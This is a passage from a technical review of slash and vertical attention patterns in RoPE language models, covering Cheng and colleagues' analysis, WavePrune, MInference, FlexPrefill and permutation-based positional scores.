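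| Gemma, layer 26 head 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.775 (14) | 0.726 (17) | 0.283 (348) |

In each model, the average $r_1$ of the slash heads is above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and the average over all heads is lower. A rank-one matrix can contain vectors of very different lengths, so Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the lengths vary. On average, the standard deviation of the lengths was at most 12% of their mean.

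However, even if the query is constant, the attention logit depends on the content of the attended token as well as the lag when the keys differ. In head 7 of layer 18 in Qwen, the part of the keys outside their main direction is about 0.65 times as long as the part along it, so content could still affect the logit even though the head's diagonal is almost perfect.

The last head in the table has a perfect diagonal although neither its queries nor its keys are close to rank one, so near-constant queries and keys can't be necessary at lag 0. A head in such a late layer might match each token with itself, because even two copies of the same word have different hidden states by then.

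Cheng and colleagues also compressed the models by substituting low-rank approximations for query and key matrices that used few directions, whether or not the matrices belonged to slash heads. Removing 6.5% of the query and key parameters changed Qwen's average score on an earlier version of LongBench from 37.80 to 37.84. Removing 5.9% from Llama3 lowered its score from 38.60 to 38.00. Many heads can therefore work with fewer directions than their matrices provide, but the experiment doesn't show what slash heads contribute to the model.

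### How varied tokens produce similar vectors

The hidden states vary in hundreds of directions, and the weight matrices are not low-rank. The query matrix of Gemma's head 7 in layer 0 needs 122 directions to cover 95% of the sum of its squared singular values, but the queries it produces need only two. The similarity comes from how the matrix acts on the hidden states.

For example, the hidden states (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A query matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged turns them into the queries (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), which have a similarity of 0.995. The matrix has full rank and the hidden states differ, but the queries are almost the same because the matrix amplifies the first coordinate, which the tokens share.

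Cheng and colleagues describe such hidden states as lying on a cone, meaning that they all make roughly the same angle with one central direction. They tested this in the first layer, where the hidden states are the token embeddings. For each head, they found the direction that contributes most to its queries or keys and measured how much the embeddings' components along that direction vary across the vocabulary. In Gemma's slash heads, the standard deviation was 4% to 8% of the mean. In Llama3's, it was 8% to 34%, so the cone is only approximate there. Along random directions, the standard deviation was 953% of the mean for Gemma and 1,312% for Llama3.

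Qwen2.5 gets its constant vectors differently, by adding a learned bias to every query and key. The paper's text is inconsistent here. It describes the part computed from the token as much larger than the bias, but then concludes that large biases make the vectors nearly constant. The measured lengths in the first layer support the conclusion:

| Qwen head in layer 0 | Query from token | Query bias | Key from token | Key bias |
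|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 466.6 |
| 7 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 281.8 |
| 15 | 12.1 | 160.0 | 7.5 | 238.0 |
| 23 | 5.6 | 17.1 | 9.2 | 109.0 |

The key biases are 12 to 66 times as long as the part of the key that depends on the token. In most of these heads, the query bias is only one to three times as long as the token-dependent part of the query. The bias explanation is therefore strong for Qwen's keys and weaker for its queries.

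Writing out the logit shows what each bias does. If $q_i$ and $k_j$ are now the parts that depend on the tokens, and $b_Q$ and $b_K$ are the biases, then

$$(q_i+b_Q)^\top R^{-\Delta}(k_j+b_K)=b_Q^\top R^{-\Delta}b_K+q_i^\top R^{-\Delta}b_K+b_Q^\top R^{-\Delta}k_j+q_i^\top R^{-\Delta}k_j .$$

The first term depends only on the lag, while the second also depends on the attending token. A large $b_K$ amplifies both. A head with a large key bias can therefore favor different lags for different attending tokens, even if its scores don't depend on the content of the tokens it attends to. In GPT-2, which does not use RoPE, a query bias helps to produce the vertical line of a sink.

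All of this concerns the first layer. Slash heads in later layers also have near-constant queries or keys, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the hidden states there lie on a cone, because those states depend on what all the earlier layers have added.

### How rotations add up to a line

When queries and keys are constant, each rotating pair has a fixed strength $a_r$ and starting angle $\varphi_r$ as well as its frequency $g_r$, so the logit becomes a sum of cosines in the lag:

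$$s(\Delta)=\sum_r a_r\cos(g_r\Delta-\varphi_r).$$

The sum is large at a lag where most of the cosines are near their maximum. Barbero's construction is the special case in which all the cosines peak at the same lag.

Suppose a head uses three pairs of equal strength, with frequencies 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and all three are aligned at lag 1. The middle column gives their sum. The last column adds a slower pair with frequency 0.05:

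| Lag | Frequencies 1, 0.5, 0.25 | With 0.05 added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.39 | 3.39 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 3.39 |
| 26 | 2.99 | 3.30 |
| 127 | 2.93 | 3.93 |

With three pairs, the peak at lag 1 almost recurs at lag 26, because the extra 25 steps turn the pairs by almost exactly four, two and one full circles. If the head multiplies these sums by 10, a token at lag 26 receives 89% as much attention as the previous token. Adding the slow pair cuts this to about 0.1%, because that pair turns by only 1.25 radians over those 25 steps and is out of alignment at lag 26. The slow pair hardly affects the contrast between lag 1 and its neighbours.

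The slow pair completes a full rotation after about 126 steps, so the peak nearly returns at lag 127. An even slower pair would suppress that repeat and produce a later one.

### Removing frequency bands

To test which frequencies matter, Cheng and colleagues divided 64 pairs into high, medium and low frequency bands, stopped the rotation of six pairs at a time from a single band, and recomputed the slash scores. In Llama 3, which has a base of 500,000, pairs in the high band take between 6 and about 380 tokens to complete a full rotation, those in the medium band take between about 470 and 28,000, and those in the low band take longer still.

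| Head | Lag | Original | High band altered | Medium band altered | Low band altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 0 head 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Llama3, layer 14 head 26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen, layer 21 head 15 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen, layer 1 head 3 | 2 | 0.297 | 0.137 | 0.295 | 0.296 |
| Gemma, layer 13 head 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
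| Gemma, layer 0 head 1 | 4 | 0.101 | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

The first four heads clearly depend on fast rotations, as the cosine account predicts for short lags. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the high band matters most, the medium band moderately and the low band least. At short lags, the medium band has a small effect in most of the heads they report in detail.

The last two rows, both Gemma heads, don't fit the pattern. Altering any band lowers the score by the same amount in one head and raises it in the other. Because the change doesn't depend on which band is altered, it probably comes from something common to all three recomputations, so these heads provide little evidence about frequencies.

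### What the training theorem proves

Near-constant vectors and suitable frequencies could produce a line, but training might not reach that solution. Cheng and colleagues therefore prove that training does reach it in a small model with two attention layers, one head per layer and no feed-forward networks.

Each prompt alternates inputs and answers, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$, and ends with a question $x_q$. The answers follow a linear rule, $y=w\cdot x$, with a new $w$ for each prompt. The inputs come from a finite set, so the model can find an earlier copy of the question and copy its answer. This requires an induction circuit in which the first layer attaches each input to the answer one step after it.

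The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every embedding contains the same constant vector, with its content in separate coordinates, so the embeddings lie exactly on a cone.
- The queries and keys of the first layer can use only the constant vector, and its key matrix stays fixed.
- The frequencies that act on the constant vector add up to a spike, while those that act on content are extremely slow.
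- Gradient descent trains the first layer's query matrix and then the second layer's, starting from chosen values.

The spike condition says that for every whole number x up to the prompt length T,

$$\Bigl|\sum_r\cos(g_r x)-C_1\delta_0(x)-C_2\Bigr|\le \frac{L\,C_1}{T},$$

where $\delta_0(x)$ is 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere, and $L$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The sum must be high at zero and almost flat everywhere else.

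Under these assumptions, the first layer learns to give the previous token at least $1-\epsilon_1$ of its attention, where $\epsilon_1$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. The second layer then learns to attend to the answers of matching inputs, and the prediction error becomes small. The solution also works for linear rules outside the training distribution. The first layer learns lag 1 because each answer directly follows its input. Cheng and colleagues state that the same argument gives lag Δ if the answer comes Δ positions after its input.

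The theorem shows that gradient descent can find a slash head when the task rewards one. It doesn't explain why the first layer ignores content, because the assumptions prevent it from using content. Nor does it explain why a language model would develop slash heads at lag 2 or lag 900, since the data fix the lag in the theorem.

The spike condition is also hard to meet with real frequencies. Away from zero, a sum of 64 cosines with well-separated frequencies typically has a magnitude of about $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7, compared with 64 at the peak. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, the condition would then require L to exceed 500, although the theorem treats L as a constant regardless of prompt length. Cheng and colleagues checked the condition in the three language models by plotting the sum for the most active frequencies. The plots peak at zero, but this is much weaker than the inequality.

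### How dominant a slash head is

A head with an average slash score of 0.1 gives, on average, 90% of its attention to tokens at other lags. The average slash score, like an average sink score, also doesn't show differences between tokens.

*WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines slash dominance more strictly. For at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of the tokens, at least $1-\epsilon$ of each token's attention must fall on the chosen lag, where $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ are small. The paper describes the threshold of 0.1 as loose and 6,000 tokens as a relatively short context.

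Cheng's scores show that few heads could meet the stricter definition. With ε and η both at 0.1, a head's average score must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Several diagonal heads exceed this, at least one in each of the three models. At lag 1, only head 7 in layer 0 of Gemma exceeds it, with 0.904. The highest scores at lag 1 in Llama3 and Qwen are 0.560 and 0.699, and no head in any model scores above 0.302 at lags 2 to 4.

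Du and colleagues' example also fails their own definition. They call head 20 in layer 0 of Qwen3-8B slash-dominant at lag 1, where its attention is much higher than at neighbouring lags. But on passages from books, 95% of tokens in this head give the previous token less than about 16% of their attention. A line can therefore stand out in a plot without holding most of the attention.

### Lines hundreds of tokens back

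For lags of 500 to 5,000, Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.001. They justify this by comparing it with 1/5,000, or 0.0002, the weight each token would receive if attention were spread evenly over 5,000 tokens. But most rows in a causal attention matrix are shorter than the whole prompt, and shorter rows give each token more weight. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token 1/i in row i, so its average slash score is

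$$\frac{1}{T-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{T}\frac1i\approx\frac{\ln(T/\Delta)}{T-\Delta}.$$

With T = 6,000, this gives ln(6)/5,000, or 0.00036, at lag 1,000:

| Lag | Score with even attention | Threshold as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.00045 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00036 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.00018 | 5.5 |

The threshold is therefore easier to reach at shorter lags, where it is only about two or three times the score of a head with no preference. These are some of the lines that passed:

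| Head | Lag | Even attention | LongBench | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, layer 0 head 29 | 563 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 |
| Llama3, layer 1 head 18 | 3,827 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0080 |
| Qwen, layer 0 head 7 | 937 | 0.0004 | 0.0031 | 0.0067 |
| Qwen, layer 6 head 1 | 3,331 | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 0.0010 |
| Qwen, layer 6 head 2 | 2,294 | 0.0003 | 0.0075 | 0.0232 |

The strongest line is about 29 times the even level on LongBench and gets stronger on random tokens, so it is unlikely to be noise. But it holds less than 1% of the head's attention on real text. The evidence for other lines is much weaker. The first in the table, for example, falls below the threshold on random tokens. Some lines are also wide. Head 9 in layer 0 of Qwen passes the threshold at every lag from 912 to 930, which makes a faint band 19 tokens across.

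The lists contain no long lags for Gemma-7B. Cheng and colleagues say in one place that this is because the model's context length is too short, and in another that they found none. The second statement is more plausible, because Gemma's context of about 8,000 tokens is longer than the 6,000-token prompts.

### Repeats of a shorter lag

As in the worked example with cosines, a head that favours lag 1 can also score highly at a distant lag where its rotating pairs come back into near-alignment, which may explain some of these faint lines. Du and colleagues call such lines "ghost" sub-diagonals and prove that they are unavoidable when every query and every key is constant. For any tolerance, however small, infinitely many lags then have a logit within that tolerance of the highest one.

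Their proof treats each rotating pair like the hand of a clock:

1. Divide every clock face into a fixed number of equal arcs. At each position, record which arc each hand points to.
2. There are finitely many combinations of arcs but infinitely many positions, so some combination recurs infinitely often.
3. If two positions with the same combination are P tokens apart, moving P tokens turns every hand almost back to where it started.
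4. Adding P to the best lag therefore hardly changes the logit.

This doesn't contradict Barbero's construction, because that construction makes the query and key vectors large enough for a fixed text length, whereas Du's theorem keeps the vectors fixed and lets the text grow without limit.

The proof guarantees repeats only at enormous distances, because ten arcs per face and 64 pairs give $10^{64}$ combinations. Du and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the bound depends mainly on the pairs that contribute most, and the queries and keys may vary randomly around their means. In the Qwen3-8B head, only 7 of the 64 pairs are clearly active. Ten arcs for each of these seven pairs give 10 million combinations, which is still far beyond the context lengths considered here. However, near-repeats can come much sooner, as at lag 26 in the worked example.

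Some of Cheng's data fit this explanation. The paper gives detailed results for 20 Qwen heads with long-lag lines, and 17 of them (85%) are also on the list for lag 1, compared with about 11% of all heads in the model.

The strongest long lag, 2,294, is also close to a repeat of lag 1. With Qwen2.5's RoPE base of 1,000,000, each of the seven fastest-rotating pairs turns to within 0.67 radians of a whole number of circles over the 2,293 steps between the two lags. Any of these pairs that was aligned at lag 1 would therefore still contribute at least 78% of its maximum. The repeat is imperfect because the eighth pair ends up almost opposite its direction at lag 1. This could help explain why the head scores only 0.0075 at lag 2,294, compared with at least 0.1 at lag 1.

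The frequency experiment also supports this. For long lags, stopping the rotation of six medium-band pairs raised the slash score in 15 of the 24 heads with detailed results. In head 23 in layer 4 of Qwen, it rose from 0.0036 to 0.0103. These increases suggest that the medium frequencies often weaken the distant lines, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that high and medium frequencies matter most at long lags too. In the worked example, the slow pair also weakens the repeat at lag 26.

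Du and colleagues tested whether models need the repeats by removing them. Their method, WavePrune, lets each pair contribute to the logit only up to the lag at which it completes its first circle. They applied it without retraining to five models and tested them on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, with inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Original | With WavePrune |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral3-3B | 39.1 | 39.7 |
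| Qwen3-8B | 35.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 38.2 | 35.2 |

Removing the distant lines raised the scores of four models, though three improved only slightly. Scores should have fallen if those lines carried important information. Llama3.1-8B did get worse, and Du and colleagues list the variation between models as a limitation. The method also changes every head, including those that find distant tokens by content, so the gains can't be attributed to slash heads alone.

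In a smaller experiment on short lags, Du and colleagues trained models on sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous four, modulo 1,000, so the model needs exactly lags 1 to 4. When sequence length increased from 2,048 tokens in training to 4,096 in testing, the ordinary model's attention to nearby tokens fell to 76.7% of its earlier level, compared with 82.8% for a model trained with WavePrune. The result fits the idea that distant repeats take attention away from the lags a head needs, but a longer row also spreads attention over more tokens even without repeats.

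### What a comparison without RoPE would add

Cheng and colleagues tested only models with RoPE. They suggest that ALiBi might also support slash heads on unfamiliar text, while NoPE and sinusoidal embeddings might make such heads depend more on context, but they leave these comparisons to future work. Their experiments explain how three models with RoPE produce slash lines, but do not show that RoPE makes the lines more common. RoPE is clearly not required at lag 1, since Li found strong previous-token heads in models with learned absolute embeddings and with ALiBi.

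If the cosine account is right, a model with a learned relative bias should have no faint lines at the longer lags where rotating pairs realign, because it has no such pairs. This could be tested by comparing models that have the same size and training data and differ only in their positional encoding. If they all showed lines at lags such as 2,294, something else would have to be causing them, perhaps the prompts.

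## Heads that combine vertical and slash lines

The slash scores in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* exclude attention to the first four tokens, because a sink there would distort the scores. But many heads have both vertical lines at a few important tokens and slash lines at several lags. This mixed pattern became familiar through engineering work on long prompts. Computing every cell of the attention matrix takes too long for these prompts, so engineers looked for a small set of cells that holds most of the attention, and found that columns and slash lines contain most of it.

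### How one head can have both

Queries and keys have a part that all tokens share and a part that differs between tokens. If $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the averages over a text and $k_j'$ is the difference between key j and the average, two of the terms in a RoPE logit are

$$\bar q^\top R^{-\Delta}\,\bar k\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar q^\top R^{-\Delta}\,k_j' .$$

The left term depends only on the lag, so it produces slash lines. The right term depends on the attended token, and it hardly changes with the lag if it comes mostly from slowly rotating pairs. In that case, a token for which this term is large gets extra weight from every later position, which produces a vertical line.

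Suppose that in a row of 100 tokens the logit is 6 for BOS, 5 for the previous token, 4 for an important name and 0 for everything else. BOS then receives 57% of the attention, the previous token 21% and the name 8%, and the other 97 tokens share 14%. A head with similar weights throughout a text would count as a sink by Gu's threshold of 0.3 and as a slash head at lag 1 by Cheng's threshold of 0.1.

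### The three head types in MInference

Before a model can answer, it has to process the whole prompt, a stage called pre-filling. *MInference 1.0* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model took 30 minutes to pre-fill a million tokens on one A100 graphics processor, and that attention took up more than 90% of this time. Most of that work contributes little, since about 4,000 columns held 96.8% of LLaMA-3-8B's attention in a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

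MInference computes only part of each attention matrix, using one of three patterns for each head:

- A-shape: the first tokens and a window of recent ones, the same fixed pattern that StreamingLLM keeps.
- Vertical-slash: selected columns and selected slash lines.
- Block-sparse: selected square blocks, for heads whose attention falls in scattered clusters.

Jiang and colleagues assign a pattern to each head in advance. They try several settings that require about the same amount of computation on a single prompt of 30,000 tokens, and choose the one whose output is closest to full attention's. The vertical-slash settings range from 30 vertical lines with 2,048 slash lines to 3,000 vertical lines with 200 slash lines.

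More than 90% of heads received the vertical-slash label, but a head with this label isn't necessarily a slash head in Cheng's sense. The label marks the best of three approximations, and an A-shape is a special case of vertical-slash, with columns at the first tokens and slash lines at all short lags. The slash lines can also be very faint. If a head keeps 2,048 of them, their average weight in a row is at most 0.0005, compared with Cheng's threshold of 0.1 for short lags.

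### Choosing lines from the last 64 queries

The type of each head stays fixed, but MInference selects new columns and slash lines for every prompt:

1. Compute the attention weights of the last 64 tokens over the whole prompt.
2. Add up the weights in each column and along each slash line.
3. Keep the columns and slash lines with the highest totals, up to the numbers set for that head.
4. Extend them over the whole matrix and compute attention only there.

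The method assumes that lines visible in the last 64 rows also run through the earlier ones. It also counts every weight twice, because each cell belongs to one column and one slash line. In the last two rows of the five-token matrix with the sink, the BOS column totals 0.93. Lag 3 has the same total because "sat" attends to BOS at that lag, even though the head does not consistently attend three tokens back.

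With 64 rows, the column total stands out much more clearly, but the column still adds to the slash totals. If every row gives one token a weight of 0.73, that token adds 0.73 to each of 64 neighbouring slash lines. A genuine slash line would need an average weight of 0.011 to reach the same total, and the strongest distant line in Cheng's data averaged only 0.0075 on real text. The extra lines lie in the corner of the matrix and contain at most 64 cells each if the heavy column is BOS, but they run through half the text if it is a token in the middle of the prompt. The published algorithm doesn't remove the columns before adding up the slash lines, so some of the lines it selects may be traces of important tokens.

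### What the selected lines contribute

MInference reduced the pre-filling time for a million tokens from 30 minutes to 3, but the speedup at 100,000 tokens was only 1.8 times. With MInference, the average score on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, rose from 84.4 to 87.0 for a long-context version of LLaMA-3-8B and fell from 78.1 to 74.7 for Yi-9B.

Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the method and tested the LLaMA model on InfiniteBench, whose prompts average 214,000 tokens. The average covers ten tasks. In the last two columns of the table, the model has to find a number in a long text, or the value that belongs to a given key in a long list of random pairs:

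| Attention computed | Average | Number | Key and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 38.2 | 100.0 | 14.4 |
| MInference | 38.8 | 100.0 | 12.8 |
| Vertical-slash for every head | 37.1 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Slash lines and only the strongest column | 35.9 | 100.0 | 4.2 |
| Columns and only the strongest slash line | 18.6 | 52.7 | 0.0 |
| Same lines and blocks for every prompt | 31.9 | 96.3 | 0.2 |
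| StreamingLLM | 23.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 |

Slash lines seem far more useful than columns here, but the comparison is uneven. The slash-line version also keeps the strongest column, probably the sink in most heads, while the column version loses nearly all of the head's attention to nearby tokens, which lies on slash lines at short lags.

The comparison with StreamingLLM is more informative, because that method also keeps the first tokens and a local window. It finds the number only 5.1% of the time, while the version with slash lines always finds it, so the selected lines outside the local window must help. But they need not reflect a preference for particular lags. If the last tokens of the prompt attend to the number, that attention adds to the slash totals, and the lines chosen as a result pass through the number in the rows for those tokens.

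### Lines that change with the input

Jiang and colleagues say that the positions of both kinds of line change with the content of the prompt. Their measurements support this best for columns. When they reused the 4,000 strongest columns from one prompt on another, the share of attention covered fell from 96.8% to 83.7%. Using the same lines for every prompt also lowered accuracy, but that experiment fixed columns, slash lines and blocks together.

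Chen (2026), in *VSPrefill*, makes the same claim about Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and shows attention maps that look clearly different for two prompts. The maps are weak evidence about slash lines in particular, because Chen doesn't measure how far their lags move. If important tokens are at different distances from the end of the two prompts, a method that samples the last rows could also select different lags even though the head's own tendency to attend at certain lags stays the same.

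In *FlexPrefill*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) select vertical and slash lines from the last 128 queries. They found that sampling other queries substantially changed the selection, which suggests that many lines don't run through the whole prompt. If every line did, any group of late queries should give roughly the same selection.

Repeated text can produce a partial line of this kind. Suppose a contract contains the same 200-token clause twice, with the copies starting 5,000 tokens apart. An induction head reading the second copy always attends 4,999 tokens back, to the token after the match, which draws a slash line 200 cells long. The line would lie elsewhere in a contract with a different distance between the copies.

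The slash heads at lags 0 to 4 in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* mostly persist on random tokens, so those lines come largely from the head rather than the text. It is therefore plausible that short slash lines are stable and that many distant ones depend on the text, but none of these papers tracks both kinds in the same heads across prompts.

### When the type of a head changes

FlexPrefill also lets a head change type between prompts. It computes how the last 128 queries distribute their attention over blocks of 128 tokens, once from all the individual queries and keys and once from only the average query and the average key of each block. It then measures how much the two distributions differ, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the result is below 0.1, FlexPrefill treats the averages as accurate enough to choose blocks separately for different parts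 of the text. Otherwise, it uses vertical and slash lines for that head.

The test checks whether averaging over blocks works, not whether the head has lines. When averaging fails, for example because attention falls on single tokens within a block, the method uses the vertical-slash pattern. Lai and colleagues also let the number of lines vary, keeping the strongest until they cover 90% or 95% of the sampled attention. On Llama-3.1-8B with RULER prompts of 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 78.1, MInference 58.2 and FlexPrefill 79.1, so settings chosen in advance, as in MInference, can fail badly. On Yi-9B at the same length, however, MInference scored slightly higher than FlexPrefill. *FAST-Prefill* (Jayanth and Prasanna, 2026) implements the same test, with the same threshold, in specialised hardware.

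### Chen's explanation of slash lines under RoPE

Chen attributes slash lines to RoPE, using a simpler condition than nearly constant queries and keys. Suppose that queries and keys vary randomly around the means $\mu_q$ and $\mu_k$, independently of each other. The expected score before softmax is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[q_i^\top R^{-\Delta}k_j\right]=\mu_q^\top R^{-\Delta}\mu_k .$$

This is a sum of cosines in the lag, as with constant queries and keys. Chen assumes that queries and keys follow Gaussian distributions, but the result follows from their means and independence alone.

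A head can therefore prefer certain lags on average even if its queries and keys vary a lot, but this preference may not produce a visible line. If the expected logit is 2 higher at one lag but token content shifts individual logits by 3 in either direction, many tokens off the line will receive more attention than those on it. Chen acknowledges that the result doesn't carry over directly to real attention, because real queries and keys don't satisfy its assumptions and softmax comes afterwards.

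Chen tested this more directly by replacing all the queries in a text with their average and all the keys with theirs, then applying RoPE. The plotted slash lines hardly changed, even though the tokens now differed only in position, so those lines must come from the shared part of the queries and keys. Averaging over coordinates instead, which destroys the separate angle of each rotating pair, moved and blurred the peaks.

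The derivation does not explain vertical lines. Its expected score depends only on the lag and so treats every column alike, but a vertical line must come from differences between keys, which the averages remove. The derivation also predicts the same slash lines for every prompt unless the means change. It can therefore explain slash lines that a head produces across prompts, but not those that an induction head produces on repeated text.

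Chen trained a small network to predict the important columns and slash lines from the keys and values. When it kept 1% of the cells, those cells held 72% of the attention. Sinks probably account for a large part of that. On RULER, Qwen3-4B averaged 78.6 with this method, 76.4 with FlexPrefill and 79.7 with full attention.

A slash line with a high weight may still be useless or harmful. In tests on Qwen3-8B with prompts of 32,000 tokens, Du and colleagues varied how far each rotating pair could turn before it stopped contributing to the logit. Scores were highest when the cut-off came slightly before one full turn, and declined when it came later. Methods that select the heaviest slash lines could therefore keep some of the distant repeats that distract the model.

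### Grids in images and video

Models that process video show the clearest case of lines that depend on the input. *MMInference* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports heads with a grid pattern of evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines. A video enters the model as one long sequence of frames, each with a fixed number of tokens, so tokens that are close together in the picture or in time can be far apart in the sequence, at regular distances.

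If a frame has 256 tokens in 16 rows of 16, the patch directly above the current one is 16 tokens back, and the patches at the same position in the two previous frames are 256 and 512 tokens back. A head that compares a patch with its neighbours in space and time would attend at these lags. With frames of 196 tokens, the last two lags would be 196 and 392.

A model trained only on frames of one size could also learn such a lag as a fixed pattern. But Li and colleagues report that the grid's spacing and starting point vary with the input, so the method has to search for both each time. It tries a list of possible spacings on the last 64 queries and chooses the one that captures the most attention.

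The same model can also show different patterns for different inputs. Llava-Video-7B mostly showed vertical and slash lines when the input was only text, but a grid appeared when video was added. Lines selected from the text covered most of the attention within the text but not within the video. Lines selected from one stretch of video worked on other stretches, even with text in between. The last 64 tokens of a mixed prompt can't represent both kinds of input, so Li and colleagues sample the last queries of each kind separately.

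## Are slash heads a distinct family?

Slash heads have similarly shaped attention patterns, but most are diagonal and previous-token heads that researchers already knew about. To count as a separate kind of head, they would also need to share a cause, a function or a response to intervention. The evidence is strongest for a shared cause, but the heads with that cause are not the same set as those selected by slash score.

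### Shape

The average slash score applies to any lag, including 0 and 1. In the short-lag lists for Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 336 of the 408 entries (82%) are at these two lags. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* describes the previous-token head of an induction circuit as a slash head with lag 1 and a threshold close to 1.

The newer part of the class consists of the other 72 entries and the faint lines hundreds or thousands of tokens back. Whether a head belongs here depends heavily on the threshold. Cheng and colleagues note that their long-lag threshold of 0.001 would count almost every head as slash-dominant at lags below 10, and leave a refined definition for long lags to future work.

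A better test of shape would compare the attention at each lag with the attention at neighboring lags. A head that gives lag 3 ten times as much attention as lags 2 and 4 has a line at lag 3, while a head whose attention fades gradually over the last ten tokens has a band. Both can have the same average slash score. In terms of shape, "slash head" is a convenient general term for heads already known plus some less familiar ones, and which heads count depends on the chosen threshold.

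### Cause

The proposed common cause is that a head's queries and keys are nearly constant, so RoPE's rotations determine where attention goes. This also holds for the long-lag heads. In both models that have them, a single direction accounts on average for more than 88% of the squared length of the queries or the keys.

Defining slash heads by this cause would exclude heads in models with other position encodings. Li's strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 and BLOOM, which have no rotations, produce the same kind of line at lag 1. This definition would also exclude some heads in RoPE models, such as the head in Gemma's layer 26 that has a perfect diagonal even though its queries and keys vary considerably.

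A broader definition would include any head whose logits depend on the lag and not on the tokens, whatever positional encoding the model uses. Applying it requires measuring whether attention depends on positions or tokens.

### Swapping tokens

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, provide such a measure. For a given attending token, let $L(x_j,j)$ be the logit for hidden state $x_j$ at position j, and let π be any reordering of the earlier positions. The head acts positionally on a text if

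$$L(x_{\pi(j)},j)=L(x_j,j)\quad\text{for every }j\text{ and }\pi,$$

and symbolically if

$$L(x_j,\pi(j))=L(x_j,j)\quad\text{for every }j\text{ and }\pi .$$

Suppose a head attends mostly from "down" to "sat" in "The cat sat down". If we swap "cat" and "sat", a positional head attends to "cat", which is now the previous token, while a symbolic head still attends to "sat".

A head can behave in both ways only if it gives all earlier tokens the same logit. Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version:

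$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{logits})\le \text{mean}(\delta_{\text{pos}}^2)+\text{mean}(\delta_{\text{sym}}^2).$$

Here $\delta_{\text{pos}}$ is the change in a position's logit when another token moves there, and $\delta_{\text{sym}}$ is the change in a token's logit when it moves to another position. If both are small, attention to the earlier tokens must be nearly even.

A RoPE head with identical keys acts positionally, whatever its queries are. This connects the definition to Cheng's result, but only for the keys. A head with constant queries and varying keys can have a high slash score and still respond to the content of the tokens it attends to.

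The definition has two limitations as a test for slash heads. It reorders only the tokens before the attending one, so it cannot show whether a diagonal head uses position or matches each token with itself. The result also depends on where the model stores position. Urrutia and colleagues point out that every NoPE head is symbolic because its logits depend only on the hidden states. The same reasoning applies to GPT-2, whose position vectors are part of the hidden states and move with them, so even its previous-token heads are symbolic by the exact definition. Swapping words in the prompt instead of reordering hidden states would leave the position vectors in place and give the opposite answer.

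### Permutation scores in trained models

For trained models, Urrutia and colleagues use a prompt of 256 statements, such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They divide the text into blocks, swap two of them, and average the final token's attention over each of the two blocks before and after the swap. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the pair of averages before the swap and the pair after it. The symbolic score is the same similarity with the order of one pair reversed.

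If two blocks have average weights of 0.06 and 0.01 and these stay in place after the swap, the positional score for that pair is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.32. If the weights are 0.06 and 0.05, the positional score is still 1, but the symbolic score is 0.98. A head with a mild preference can therefore score high on both.

In gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, heads in early layers are mostly positional and heads in late layers are mostly symbolic. But the same head can behave differently on different inputs. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the relevant statement came first in the prompt, and positional behaviour became more common as the statement moved towards the end.

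Urrutia and colleagues also scored each rotating pair as if it were a separate head. Slow pairs behaved symbolically, while moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. This fits the finding that slash lines at short lags depend on fast rotations. The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which indicates nearly even attention.

Averaging over blocks may explain this exception. A statement in the prompt has about six tokens, and the fastest pair completes a rotation in slightly more than six. Its peaks and troughs would nearly cancel within a block of that length, so a pair that strongly favours one token could appear to favour no block over another. If so, the fastest pairs could still be the ones that sharpen a previous-token line.

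One whole head, the first in layer 12, also scores high on both. Its slowest pairs have most of the key length and behave symbolically, while many of its middle pairs behave positionally. High scores on both can therefore come from a head that combines symbolic and positional information, as well as from a pair with even attention.

These scores probably provide little information about Cheng's short-lag heads. The final token is part of the question, so a head with a lag between 0 and 4 attends to other words in the question and hardly at all to the 256 statements.

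### Positional heads without a fixed lag

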